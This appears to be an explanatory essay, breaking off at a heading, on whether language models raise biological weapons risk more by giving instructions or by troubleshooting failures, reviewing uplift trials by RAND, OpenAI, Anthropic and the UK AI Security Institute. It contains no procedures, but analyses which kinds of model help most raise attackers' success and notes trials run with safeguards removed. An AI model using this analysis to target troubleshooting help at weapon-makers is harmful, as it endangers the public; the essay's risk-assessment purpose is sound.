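# Do language models add more to weapons risk by troubleshooting than by giving instructions?

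## What uplift means, and how instructions differ from troubleshooting

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program trained on huge amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary language. The text includes scientific papers, textbooks and online discussions, so the models have picked up a good deal of biology and chemistry. In 2023, a White House executive order called for tests of whether AI lowers the barriers to developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026). The AI company Anthropic wrote in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that every safety framework from a leading developer mentioned biological risk. Most of the public research also concerns biology.

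Someone trying to make a weapon could ask a model for instructions before the first attempt (what to do, in what order and with what) or for troubleshooting help after a failed one (what went wrong and what to change). Researchers disagree about which kind of help adds more, and some think neither adds much because the real obstacles are skill, materials and organisation. The disagreement is hard to follow because researchers have not agreed on a definition of "uplift", the field's word for what a model adds.

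### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift here means how much better people do at a task with a model than with the best help they would otherwise have, usually the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, defines it in nearly the same way, as the increase in a person's capability over what public tools already allow. A model that repeats a recipe from the first page of search results gives no uplift, even though it is helpful.

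Others use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses the term only for harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one version of a model to the next, with no human in the comparison. The word also implies a gain, but an experiment may find that a model made people perform worse.

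To measure uplift, researchers need a control group of people who attempt the same task without the model. They assign participants to the groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance in talent or motivation. For instance, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave one group of beginners the internet and another the internet plus several models.

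Keeping a control group free of AI is getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that search engines now have AI built in and that participants can go home and ask a chatbot. Some developers therefore limit the control group to the kind of online resources that existed in 2023. A study with that limit measures what AI as a whole has added, while a study that gives the control group today's internet measures what one model adds to the AI everybody already has.

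Researchers in these studies often switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones. The results then show what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, which may be far more than it does for an ordinary customer. The studies also differ in their tasks. In planning studies, people write a plan and experts grade it, while in laboratory trials, people do the physical work. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, reserve the phrase "real uplift" for laboratory work, because a written plan can leave out the practical know-how that a model has to supply there.

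### Ratios and points

Suppose that 10 of 100 people succeed at a task with the internet alone, and that 14 of another 100 succeed with a model as well. The ratio of the two success rates is 1.4, so the model raised the rate by 40 percent. The difference is 4 percentage points, so on average one more person succeeds for every 25 who use the model. Both figures are correct, but neither shows that the success rate without the model was 10 percent.

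| Succeed without the model | Succeed with it | Ratio | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | 14 in 100 | 1.4 | 4 points |
| 50 in 100 | 70 in 100 | 1.4 | 20 points |
| 50 in 100 | 54 in 100 | 1.08 | 4 points |
| 10 in 10,000 | 14 in 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.04 points |

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem, and the reporting rules in *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* call for both measures. A ratio tends to vary less between groups that start from different success rates, so it is easier to apply to other populations, but on its own it can lead to overstatement when the outcome is rare. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% of published trials reported both.

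Success at making a weapon is rare, so a ratio alone could make a tiny change look alarming. The gain in percentage points alone can make a serious change look small, because a single extra success might kill many people and the number of extra successes depends on how many people try. A gain of four percentage points would add an average of 0.4 successes across ten attempts and forty across a thousand.

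A separate problem is that a difference between groups could be due to chance. With only 100 people in each group, a result of 14 against 10 is compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 13, or a ratio between roughly 0.65 and 3, so an experiment of that size could not establish whether the model helped. Gupta and colleagues guard against both problems by calling uplift "material" only when it is statistically significant and amounts to at least a tenth of the graders' scale.

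### Four kinds of help, and one loaf of bread

For a beginner who wants to bake bread, instructions are the help that comes first: how much flour, water, salt and yeast to use, how long to knead, and how hot the oven should be. Some writers call this recipe provision.

The first loaf comes out flat. The baker now needs troubleshooting, which means working out the likely cause of a failure and what to change. A good adviser asks how old the yeast was and how cold the kitchen was, and suggests stirring a little yeast into warm, sugared water to see whether it froths. If it does not, the baker should buy fresh yeast. No recipe could cover all of this, because the advice depends on the baker's own yeast and kitchen.

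Validation means judging whether a plan or result is sound before relying on it. The baker might ask whether a recipe from a dubious website has too much salt, or whether a loaf is cooked through before serving it. Optimisation means improving something that already works, such as by getting a better crust, doubling the batch or making the same loaf in half the time.

In a real conversation, the four kinds of help overlap. Suppose the baker shows a model a draft recipe, and the model notices that the yeast is missing. This looks like troubleshooting, but the baker hasn't baked anything yet and ends up with the same sound plan that a request for a recipe would have produced. The answer to a question about a flat loaf is also often a new set of instructions. The cleanest way to divide the help is by whether it arrives before the first physical attempt. Help that does counts as instructions,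 whatever form it takes. Validation can fall on either side of that line, depending on whether the baker is checking a recipe or a loaf.

Gupta and colleagues designed a study around the same overlap. Their 527 participants, who had a little scientific training, wrote plans in three groups. One group worked with a model from the start, one worked without it, and one planned without it on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. The researchers measured what they call generative uplift by comparing plans written with and without the model, and revisionist uplift by comparing the revised plans with their first drafts. In at least one field, the two kinds of uplift moved significantly in opposite directions, which is good evidence that studying how models help people write plans cannot replace studying how they help people improve them.

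However, the revisionist figure also includes whatever a person gains from another day's thought, because no group came back on the second day to revise without a model. It doesn't measure troubleshooting either, because nobody carried out a plan and so the participants had no failure to diagnose.

### What a recipe leaves out

Even a careful recipe omits a great deal, including tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down, or seldom written down, and that people learn by practice or from colleagues. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described it by saying "we can know more than we can tell". *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) divides it into three kinds, following an earlier paper in which James Revill and Catherine Jefferson applied the sociologist Harry Collins's work to weapons programmes.

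Weak tacit knowledge could be put into words but rarely is. A baker may never mention that the shop's oven runs hot. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins calls this kind "relational" and says it is tacit for no deep reason, only because the expert is keeping a secret or has not realised what the learner needs to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge is a skill of the hands and eyes, such as knowing by feel when dough has been kneaded enough. Communal tacit knowledge develops when specialists in different subjects work together, and it is spread across the team, so no single member could explain all of it.

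An adviser that works through text could in principle convey most of the weak kind, even when no expert has spelled the knowledge out. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave a model transcripts of expert mathematics tutors responding to pupils' mistakes, and had it write down the steps the tutors seemed to be following. Novices who received those steps came closer to the experts than novices who received the experts' own explanations of their method. However, tutoring by chat is done in words, and the model had records of experts at work. Where experts leave no such record, a model has less information to draw on.

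Text can convey only part of somatic knowledge. In *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, Gourlay retells a well-known story about a home bread-making machine whose first prototype made poor bread. A master baker could not tell the engineers what he did differently, so one of them apprenticed herself to him and noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it. Once she had seen the twist, she could describe it in a sentence, so that part of his skill had been weak tacit knowledge all along. Gourlay doubts that the twist explains the machine's success, since kneading does not affect taste and the engineers changed many other things. *The bread-making machine* (2007) reports on baking with and without such a machine, and finds that it copies only a few of a baker's actions and that its users supply the rest. Similarly, a text adviser can explain what to look for and how to practise,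 but the learner still has to do the practising.

Communal knowledge is the hardest case, partly because the term has two meanings. Collins uses it to mean something like a society's shared sense of what counts as right, including how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable, and he thinks nobody can make this explicit as far as we can foresee. *Large language models and scientific discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) adds that scientists build much of their judgement by talking within closed groups, and language models currently have no access to those conversations. Revill and Jefferson use the term to mean that specialists pool what they know. A model might do better in this sense because it can answer questions from several disciplines, though it would still not have worked alongside the team.

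The same division applies within troubleshooting. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues, 2026), by scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, ranks laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. It puts recognising common failures, which have documented remedies, at weeks to months, optimising a procedure at months to years, and diagnosing undocumented failures at years. These estimates come from the scientists' own experience, and how high a barrier tacit knowledge forms is disputed. The distinction is still useful, because a control group with the internet can look up a documented fault, such as dead yeast in baking. A good adviser could add most where a fault appears in no book, but that is also where a model trained on written text is least certain to be a good adviser.

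### Who is asking, and what the question is

The size of the uplift, and perhaps its timing, may depend on the user. A novice has little or no hands-on laboratory experience, though researchers define the term differently. Half of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial were studying or had studied biological subjects, while Gupta and colleagues required some relevant coursework and excluded anyone with a completed degree in the field. A trained user already has relevant professional skills. An organised programme, run by a state or a large group, has several trained people, equipment and money.

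Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting support, while physical execution continues to hold them back. They suggest that experts gain speed and breadth more than new foundations. They expect states' relative gains to be small because their baseline is already high, but those gains may matter more in absolute terms. For example, if a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2% and a state programme's from 60% to 66%, the ratio would be 2 for the novice and only 1.1 for the state, but the state would gain six percentage points and the novice one.

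The question is how much of the uplift a model gives to a particular kind of user comes before the first attempt and how much comes after. The answer depends on how many attempts the user can make. Suppose each of the baker's loaves has a 10% chance of rising. Better instructions raise the chance to 14% for every loaf. Good troubleshooting leaves the first loaf at 10% but adds 4 percentage points after each failure. If the baker has flour for two loaves, instructions help more, giving a 26% chance of at least one success, compared with 23% for troubleshooting. With three loaves, the two kinds of help are about equal. With five, troubleshooting is ahead, 63% to 53%.

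The numbers are invented, but the pattern would hold wherever help after a failure builds up from one attempt to the next. Short experiments will therefore tend to make instructions look more useful, and a patient, well-supplied user has more to gain from troubleshooting than a hurried one. The two also interact, since a better first plan leaves fewer failures to diagnose. A single figure for uplift therefore cannot show which kind of help adds more, and Chan and colleagues ask that future studies measure planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately.

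## The view that instructions are the main contribution

The argument that instructions matter most is about people who never make a first attempt. Someone with bad intentions and no training can find a lot of biology online, but much of it is in papers that specialists wrote for each other. The sources disagree, and a beginner can't tell which to trust or what order the steps go in. On this view, most such people give up before they buy any equipment, and a model that picks out the relevant material, orders it and explains it in plain language removes the barrier that stopped them.

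Anthropic argued along these lines in 2025, when it described the internet as "cluttered with contradictory and misleading information" and suggested that a sufficiently advanced model could guide a user to what is reliable. It also expects people who want to build weapons to turn to chatbots, much as they once turned from printed manuals to search engines. An earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), treats wider access to existing knowledge as the key way language models could raise the risk. On that account, models increase the number of people who could carry out an attack, but do not make the worst possible attack any worse.

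An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 1,000 people want to make a weapon, 10 of them come up with a workable plan, and one of those 10 succeeds. If a model raises the number with a workable plan from 10 to 40, the expected number of successes rises to four, even though nobody has become better at laboratory work. Troubleshooting would have to raise the success rate from 10% to 40% to have the same effect. Troubleshooting alone also couldn't produce more than ten successes, because the other 990 people would still have no workable plan.

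The weak point is the assumption that the 30 newcomers are as capable as the original 10. The newcomers are the people who couldn't find their way through the literature alone, and they may do no better in a laboratory. If only one in a hundred of them succeeds, the expected number of successes rises from 1 to just 1.3. So besides its claim about models, the view has to assume that these people mostly lack information and can manage the rest once they have it.

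Early company safeguards reflected the same worry about how many people could build weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires the company to strengthen its protections once a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy's stated reason is that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage. In May 2025 the company activated those protections for Claude Opus 4, including classifiers that block a narrow range of information about biological weapons.

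The details in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) fit the instructions view less well. The experts Anthropic consulted thought that most of the danger lay in help with long processes over repeated conversations, so the company did not design its classifiers to block single facts that anyone can look up. Help that goes on for weeks is more like tutoring than a recipe, and some of it would come after something had gone wrong. The safeguards were meant to keep dangerous help from novices, but they are not evidence that Anthropic thought instructions mattered more than troubleshooting.

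### What the 2023 models added

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an early public test in a classroom at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour questioning chatbots, including GPT-4, about how someone might cause a pandemic, then reported what they had learned. Soice and colleagues concluded that models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

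That conclusion goes well beyond what the exercise could show. No group worked without chatbots, so there is no way to tell how much the chatbots added beyond an hour of ordinary searching. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, and they had heard experts discuss biological risk earlier in the course. Soice and colleagues call it a qualitative exercise, not a rigorous experiment. They also concede that published instructions are already so detailed that a user has little need for a chatbot to walk them through, and they see the chatbot's strength in supplying context and acting as a sounding board.

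RAND added the missing control group in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Teams of three researchers played malicious groups in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed models from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale, discussed their differences and scored the plans again. RAND combined the biology and security scores with a geometric mean, which pulls down the score of a plan that is strong in one area and very weak in the other.

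Teams with the internet alone averaged 3.52, and teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. No plan reached the part of the scale labelled satisfactory. But with only four internet-only teams and eight teams with a model, the study could have detected only a large effect. The published scores are compatible with the models having lowered scores by as much as about 1.2 points or raised them by as much as about 0.8.

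Three more teams, outside this main comparison, bear on who benefits. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or of language models. Both had access to a model, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all 15. That seems to count against the idea that a model helps beginners over the first barrier, but no similar team worked without a model, so they might have done even worse alone. The third team knew language models very well and ranked first. Mouton and colleagues attributed its score to diligent reading of the scientific literature. Fewer experts marked its plan, and they did so without the joint discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores.

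The conversation logs suggest two reasons for the null result. One of the models refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. The other answered more freely but made mistakes, and one team thought the time it spent checking answers might have cancelled out the benefit. The study therefore tested 2023 models with their safeguards on, and the models may have been able to provide more information than they did.

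OpenAI ran a larger study at about the same time, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), with 100 people who worked alone. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to use the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4. Everyone did five research tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Specialists from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks and marked the answers out of ten, without knowing who had used the model.

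GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. It raised completeness by similar amounts, perhaps only because models write longer answers, and it saved no time. OpenAI reported that none of these gains was statistically significant. The researchers had used a stricter threshold because they made many comparisons, and some could have looked significant by chance. The difference in total accuracy would have been significant if they had tested it alone, without that correction. Critics objected to the correction at the time, according to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. It reduces false alarms but makes a real effect easier to miss, which OpenAI acknowledged may be the more serious mistake in a study meant to give early warning.

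Walsh also criticised the marking. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for correct later ones, and so could score about the same as someone who had found nothing. The rule makes sense for judging whether a plan would work, since a plan with a broken first step won't, but it is a poor way to measure how much a model taught people.

The biologists' larger gain may not count against this view, which is mainly about beginners, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The biologists had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary one, and some of them spent a good deal of time struggling with its safeguards. OpenAI advised against comparing the two groups, and we can't tell from the study whether the difference came from the people or from the version of the model.

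### What later models changed

These studies are out of date because they tested models from 2023 or earlier. Anthropic ran trials with newer models in 2025 and got quite different results. Participants had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Two trials tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one with outside participants and one with Anthropic's own staff. The next round tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, with 8 to 10 outside participants in each group.

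| Model | Average score, internet only | Average score with the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outside participants | 24% | 50% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic staff | 27% | 57% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.5 |

The groups were small, but the gap for Opus 4 is 38 percentage points, and Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points either way on each of the two scores. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, whether that margin is the spread of the scores or a 95% confidence interval. The contrast with RAND's result is therefore real, but the better model is only one difference between the studies. Anthropic's participants also faced no safeguards and did not have to check answers against a deadline weeks away.

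The ratios are less reliable than the gap. Deloitte changed its rubric between the two rounds, and under the new version the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1 to 1.53. That drop is larger than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, so the table's first two rows can't be compared with its last two. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) found a problem with the threshold Anthropic had set for significant additional risk. It was a fivefold uplift, but five times the control group's 25% is 125%, which no model could have reached if scores stop at 100%. Anthropic's lower threshold, below which it considered the risk acceptable, was an uplift of 2.8, or a score of 70%, and Opus 4 came within seven points of that.

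It is also unclear what a score of 63% means, because Anthropic has not published the rubric. Ho and Berg complain that outsiders must take such results on trust, but they think the company was largely justified in adding protections because the evidence could not rule out the danger.

The control group's 25% is also a slightly artificial baseline. According to its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic, like some other developers, compares its models with the tools of 2023, so a rival company's chatbot might have closed much of the gap.

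For a while, most of the evidence about newer models came from Anthropic. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a tally of seven developers, lists a trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. OpenAI is one of the six, so the tally evidently leaves out the GPT-4 study. Government researchers have since found a similar pattern. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that, in a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult virology procedure as those with only the internet. The absolute gain can't be worked out from this ratio alone. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that in late 2024 models first wrote protocols that experts judged accurate, and that laboratory work has since shown such protocols to be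 feasible.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also found that novices with models did far better than novices without them on a range of written biology tasks, and planning trials with PhD biologists have found gains too. RAND published Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), whose title is close to the opposite of RAND's 2024 finding. The two are compatible, since Mouton and colleagues had warned that their 2024 result might not last. It now seems fairly safe to say that a good model helps a beginner write a much better plan than the internet does.

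### If the information is already public

The main objection to this view is that the instructions are already on the internet. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the classroom exercise, the RAND and OpenAI studies, and a short statement by Anthropic that its Claude 3 model gave "minor uplift". Only the classroom exercise lacked a comparison with internet access. The RAND and OpenAI researchers had found no significant gain, and Anthropic had not made clear whether its own was significant. Peppin and colleagues concluded that access to a model did not meaningfully raise the risk beyond that from internet access. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a US advisory body, had said much the same in January 2024.

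OpenAI's researchers supplied some of the best evidence for this objection. They were surprised at how much dangerous material was online, and found that a quick search turned up both step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips. Since biological terrorism has still been rare, they reasoned that the bottleneck was more likely to be something else, such as access to a laboratory or expertise in using one. If public instructions make a model's instructions redundant, public troubleshooting tips make at least some of its troubleshooting redundant too.

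The reply is that access to information is different from usable guidance. A library that contains every page of a good plan, scattered among thousands of other pages, doesn't give a beginner a plan. The best evidence is the control groups in the planning studies, which show what people do with the internet when they are trying hard. RAND's internet-only teams each had up to 240 hours to work and usually included a biologist, but they averaged 3.52 out of 9, a score that indicates significant flaws on that scale. Anthropic's control group scored 25%. Both groups should have done better if access were enough.

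Anthropic's trials are more direct evidence, because all participants had the internet and only some had Claude. Models learn largely from public text, so most of the extra 38 points must have come from finding, choosing and arranging published information, which is what proponents of the instructions view say models are good for. The RAND participants' comments suggest why this benefit did not show up in 2023. One team said that its model just saved time and that a paper would give them 90% of what they needed. That is reasonable for a team with a biologist, but a novice may not know which paper to open or how to read it.

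The rarity of attacks doesn't settle the matter either. Attacks would be rare if skill or equipment were the obstacle, but also if very few people could understand the published instructions, or if very few wanted to carry out an attack. Other evidence in the historical record might distinguish between these explanations.

The first half of the objection was a fair reading of the evidence in 2024 but has weakened since. The second half has held up better. Peppin and colleagues stress that information is only an early step, and that a person who has it still needs materials, equipment and specialist training to make anything. They knew of no experiment that connected better information to success at the later steps. Even a plan that graders rate highly is not a working result, and in Anthropic's trials every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one error that counted as a critical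 failure. Anthropic later reported that the Claude 4 groups made substantially fewer such errors, though a single one is enough to make a plan fail.

Peppin and colleagues also noticed that Gryphon Scientific, which did the scoring for OpenAI's study, had been involved in most of the other studies they reviewed. Deloitte bought the firm in April 2024 and later scored Anthropic's trials. Much of the evidence on both sides may therefore depend on one group's idea of a good plan. That idea may well be right, but nobody has checked the group's scores against laboratory results.

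### Why planning studies cannot settle it

These studies didn't test the most important premise of the instructions view, which is that most people never begin and that a model changes this. The researchers recruited participants, gave them a scenario and told them to write a plan, so the results show how good a plan people write once they have started, not whether a model leads more people to start. In OpenAI's study, people with GPT-4 didn't rate the tasks as any easier than people without it did. That is weak evidence against the premise, since GPT-4 is now an old model and the participants were supervised, but it is the closest any of these studies came to testing it.

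Like the study by Gupta and colleagues, planning trials end before anything can fail. They give no marks for diagnosing a failed experiment, so any uplift they find will look like uplift from instructions, even if troubleshooting were ten times as valuable as instructions. Anthropic accepts that planning trials are much weaker than real-world ones, and says that its best estimates of how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the world rely on a probabilistic model.

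An invented example shows how much such a translation depends on whether people can fix the mistakes in their plans. Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must eventually be right. A person with only the internet writes a plan with seven wrong steps, and a person with a model writes one with four, which is roughly the gap between 25% and 63%. Both plans fail as written. If each person has a 10% chance of finding and fixing any given mistake, the better plan works one time in 10,000 and the worse one almost never. If that chance is 90%, the better plan works 66% of the time and the worse one 48%, so the same improvement in planning adds 18 percentage points.

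## The view that troubleshooting and validation are the main contribution

The second view builds on the ten-step example, where the result depended on whether people could find and fix their mistakes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, states this view most clearly in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that his concern is "not merely fixed or static knowledge". He worries that a model could guide someone of average ability through a complex process that might otherwise go wrong, much as a support line helps a customer with a faulty computer, though probably over weeks or months.

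On this view, a model adds little by repeating instructions that are already public. First attempts usually fail, even with good instructions. Unlike a document, an interactive adviser can answer questions about a particular failure, so most of what a model adds comes after something has gone wrong.

### From public instructions to an interactive adviser

The argument starts from the sceptics' objection to the instructions view, that the information is already online. This objection doesn't fully separate instructions from troubleshooting, because OpenAI's researchers found troubleshooting tips online as well as methods. Amodei doesn't fully accept it, saying that Google never held all the necessary information because certain key steps and a lot of practical know-how were missing. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that a determined person can find enough to make a first attempt.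 People who can't get that far need instructions first, so the instructions view still holds for them.

Ordinary science offers good evidence for the second step. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. None of the papers gave enough detail for the team to design a protocol without asking the original scientists, who gave little or no help with about four in ten of the experiments. Other scientists reviewed the new protocols before work began, yet 67% of the protocols tried in the laboratory still needed changes. The team completed 50 of the 193 experiments.

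These were professionals with careful plans, so a beginner would presumably do worse. But a protocol that needs changes hasn't necessarily failed, and papers reporting new findings leave out more detail than manuals for standard techniques do. In a pilot Anthropic ran in 2024 with eight people and fairly basic laboratory tasks, even the participants with only the internet did surprisingly well. First attempts probably fail more often than not in difficult or unusual work, but that is doubtful for routine work.

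Ouagrham-Gormley, who rejects the argument's conclusion, explains in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* why documents fall short. Equipment, materials and expertise differ between laboratories, so people have to adapt any protocol to the place where they use it. No author can foresee every such difference. The argument's third step is that a website, in Anthropic's words, "cannot provide real-time assistance" to someone who gets into difficulty. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes practical work as mostly interpreting ambiguous results, often by eye, and deciding what to do next. Scientists learn this more in meetings and corridor conversations than from textbooks.

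People on internet forums also answer questions about particular failures, but someone making a weapon has good reason not to describe the problem to strangers. Hong and colleagues let their participants read forums but not post in them. This restriction reasonably represents the situation of a person who has to work in secret, but it would overstate what a language model adds for an honest student with helpful colleagues.

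For the fourth step, proponents point to written tests, in which leading models now give better troubleshooting advice than most specialists. The AI Security Institute puts the advantage over human experts at up to 90%. SecureBio suggests that models have combined scattered remarks from papers, forums and patents, which together amount to something like conversations with hundreds of specialists. However, experts wrote the questions in SecureBio's test, so someone who understood the failure had already described it, which a beginner would have to do alone.

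### How much know-how fits into words

The fourth step also depends on how much practical know-how a model can put into words. Brent and McKelvey argue that the idea of tacit knowledge has given safety assessors false reassurance. By their definition, know-how stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words. They therefore split a technical project into separate capabilities, called "elements of success", and ask whether a model can describe each one. These include acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, which people often assume a model cannot help with through text alone.

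Their main historical case concerns a conventional weapon. In 2011 a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training made explosives using information from open sources. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia summary of their paper, his notes show that besides following written instructions, he had to choose between alternatives, work within practical limits and repeatedly troubleshoot unexpected problems.

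The case supports the claim that diagnosis matters, but it is weak evidence about models, because he managed with the internet alone. A model might have saved him time, or made the same work possible for someone less persistent, but we can't tell which from one success. People who tried something similar and gave up seldom leave such detailed notes, so the case may also make persistence look more reliable than it is. Brent and McKelvey think his work was more complex than the laboratory handling of animal viruses. Even if they are right, living material has its own difficulties, because contamination or small changes in conditions can spoil it.

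Brent and McKelvey then questioned three models from 2024 and judged their guidance accurate. They asked the questions and assessed the answers themselves, so the dialogues show what guidance a model can produce, but a beginner might get much less from it.

Ouagrham-Gormley objects to this definition of tacit knowledge because she thinks only some of it can be reduced to tips. For the rest, a text adviser can at most help the learner judge each result and suggest what to try next. That may be enough, since many people have taught themselves to bake by trial and error, but it only works for someone with the resources to fail repeatedly.

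### Five steps and three tries

An invented example shows how much retries could matter. Suppose a project has five steps that must all succeed, and each try at a step has a 50% chance. With one try per step, the project succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If better instructions raise the chance per step to 70%, it succeeds about 17% of the time.

If the instructions stay the same but the person can try each step up to three times and notices every failure, a step fails only when all three tries fail, which happens one time in eight. Each step then succeeds 87.5% of the time, and the whole project succeeds 51% of the time.

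That depends heavily on the person noticing failures. Suppose they notice only half of them, and carrying on after a missed failure ruins the project. The chance of getting a step right is 50% on the first try, plus 12.5% on the second and about 3% on the third, or 66% in all. The project then succeeds 12% of the time, which is worse than with better instructions and a single try.

| Tries per step | Chance per try | Failures noticed | Chance that a step succeeds | Chance that all five succeed |
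|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | any share | 50% | 3% |
| 1 | 70% | any share | 70% | 17% |
| 3 | 50% | all | 87.5% | 51% |
| 3 | 50% | half | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 70% | all | 97% | 87% |

With these numbers, three tries beat better instructions only if the person notices more than about 61% of failures, which is why validation belongs in the argument alongside troubleshooting. Someone who can't check anything until the end, and so runs the whole sequence three times, also makes fifteen tries but succeeds only 9% of the time, compared with 51% for someone who checks each step as it finishes.

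If someone would notice half of the failures with the internet alone and all of them with a model, the model adds 39 percentage points. If the person would have noticed every failure anyway, the model adds nothing by pointing them out. The two kinds of help also reinforce each other, since better instructions and three tries together give 87% in the last row of the table.

With only one try, diagnosing a failure leaves the odds of success at 3%, because the person has no chance to use what they learn.

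### What the result depends on

The 51% figure depends on several assumptions, the first being that retrying a step is easy. With two tries per step instead of three, the figure falls to 24%. Each extra try takes time and materials, and may also increase the risk of discovery for someone working in secret. Amodei raises a similar objection to his own position, that a process lasting months, even with a model's help, may demand more patience than most disturbed individuals have. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because ideologically motivated terrorists have often been willing to spend much time and effort.

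Researchers also cannot always make the changes they know are needed. Errington and colleagues could make only 41% of the changes their protocols turned out to need. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts over eight weeks and gave one group several models, but only about one in twenty of that group finished the central sequence of tasks, much the same as with the internet alone.

The example also gives every retry a fresh 50% chance, and whether that is realistic depends on why the first try failed. If failures are bad luck, trying again works, and an adviser is needed only to notice the failure. If they come from a mistake the person would otherwise repeat, trying again without a diagnosis never works. The chance of success then stays at 3% however many tries the person has, and a good adviser could be responsible for the entire rise to 51%. Real failures are probably a mixture of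 the two.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that can't show how much of a model's benefit comes from troubleshooting and how much from instructions. Second attempts added one success to each group of five, but an expert had briefly guided participants in both groups who were stuck, so some people without a model also had help with troubleshooting.

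The advice also has to be correct. Suppose the person notices every failure, but half of the diagnoses are wrong and a retry based on a wrong one always fails. The chance of success on each retry drops to 25%, and the chance of finishing the project drops from 51% to 19%, only slightly better than the 17% from better instructions.

The last assumption, that the steps are independent, is probably the least realistic, because skill at one step tends to go with skill at the others. Suppose half of the people succeed 90% of the time at every step and the other half 10% of the time. The average success rate per step is still 50%, but now 30% of people finish with one try per step, and three tries raise that only to 50%. Nearly all of the gain goes to the skilled half, who rise from 59% to over 99%, while the unskilled half stay well below 1%. If beginners lack the basic skills, retries alone won't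 be enough, and the adviser would have to make each try better than the last.

Steps can also depend on each other. A flaw in the second step may not show until the fourth, in which case repeating the fourth won't help and the person has to trace the fault back. This makes a good diagnosis more valuable but harder to give. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that much of the difficulty of a weapons programme lies in fitting its stages together. A model that treats each step as an independent chance of success leaves out that difficulty.

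### Whether a beginner can use the advice

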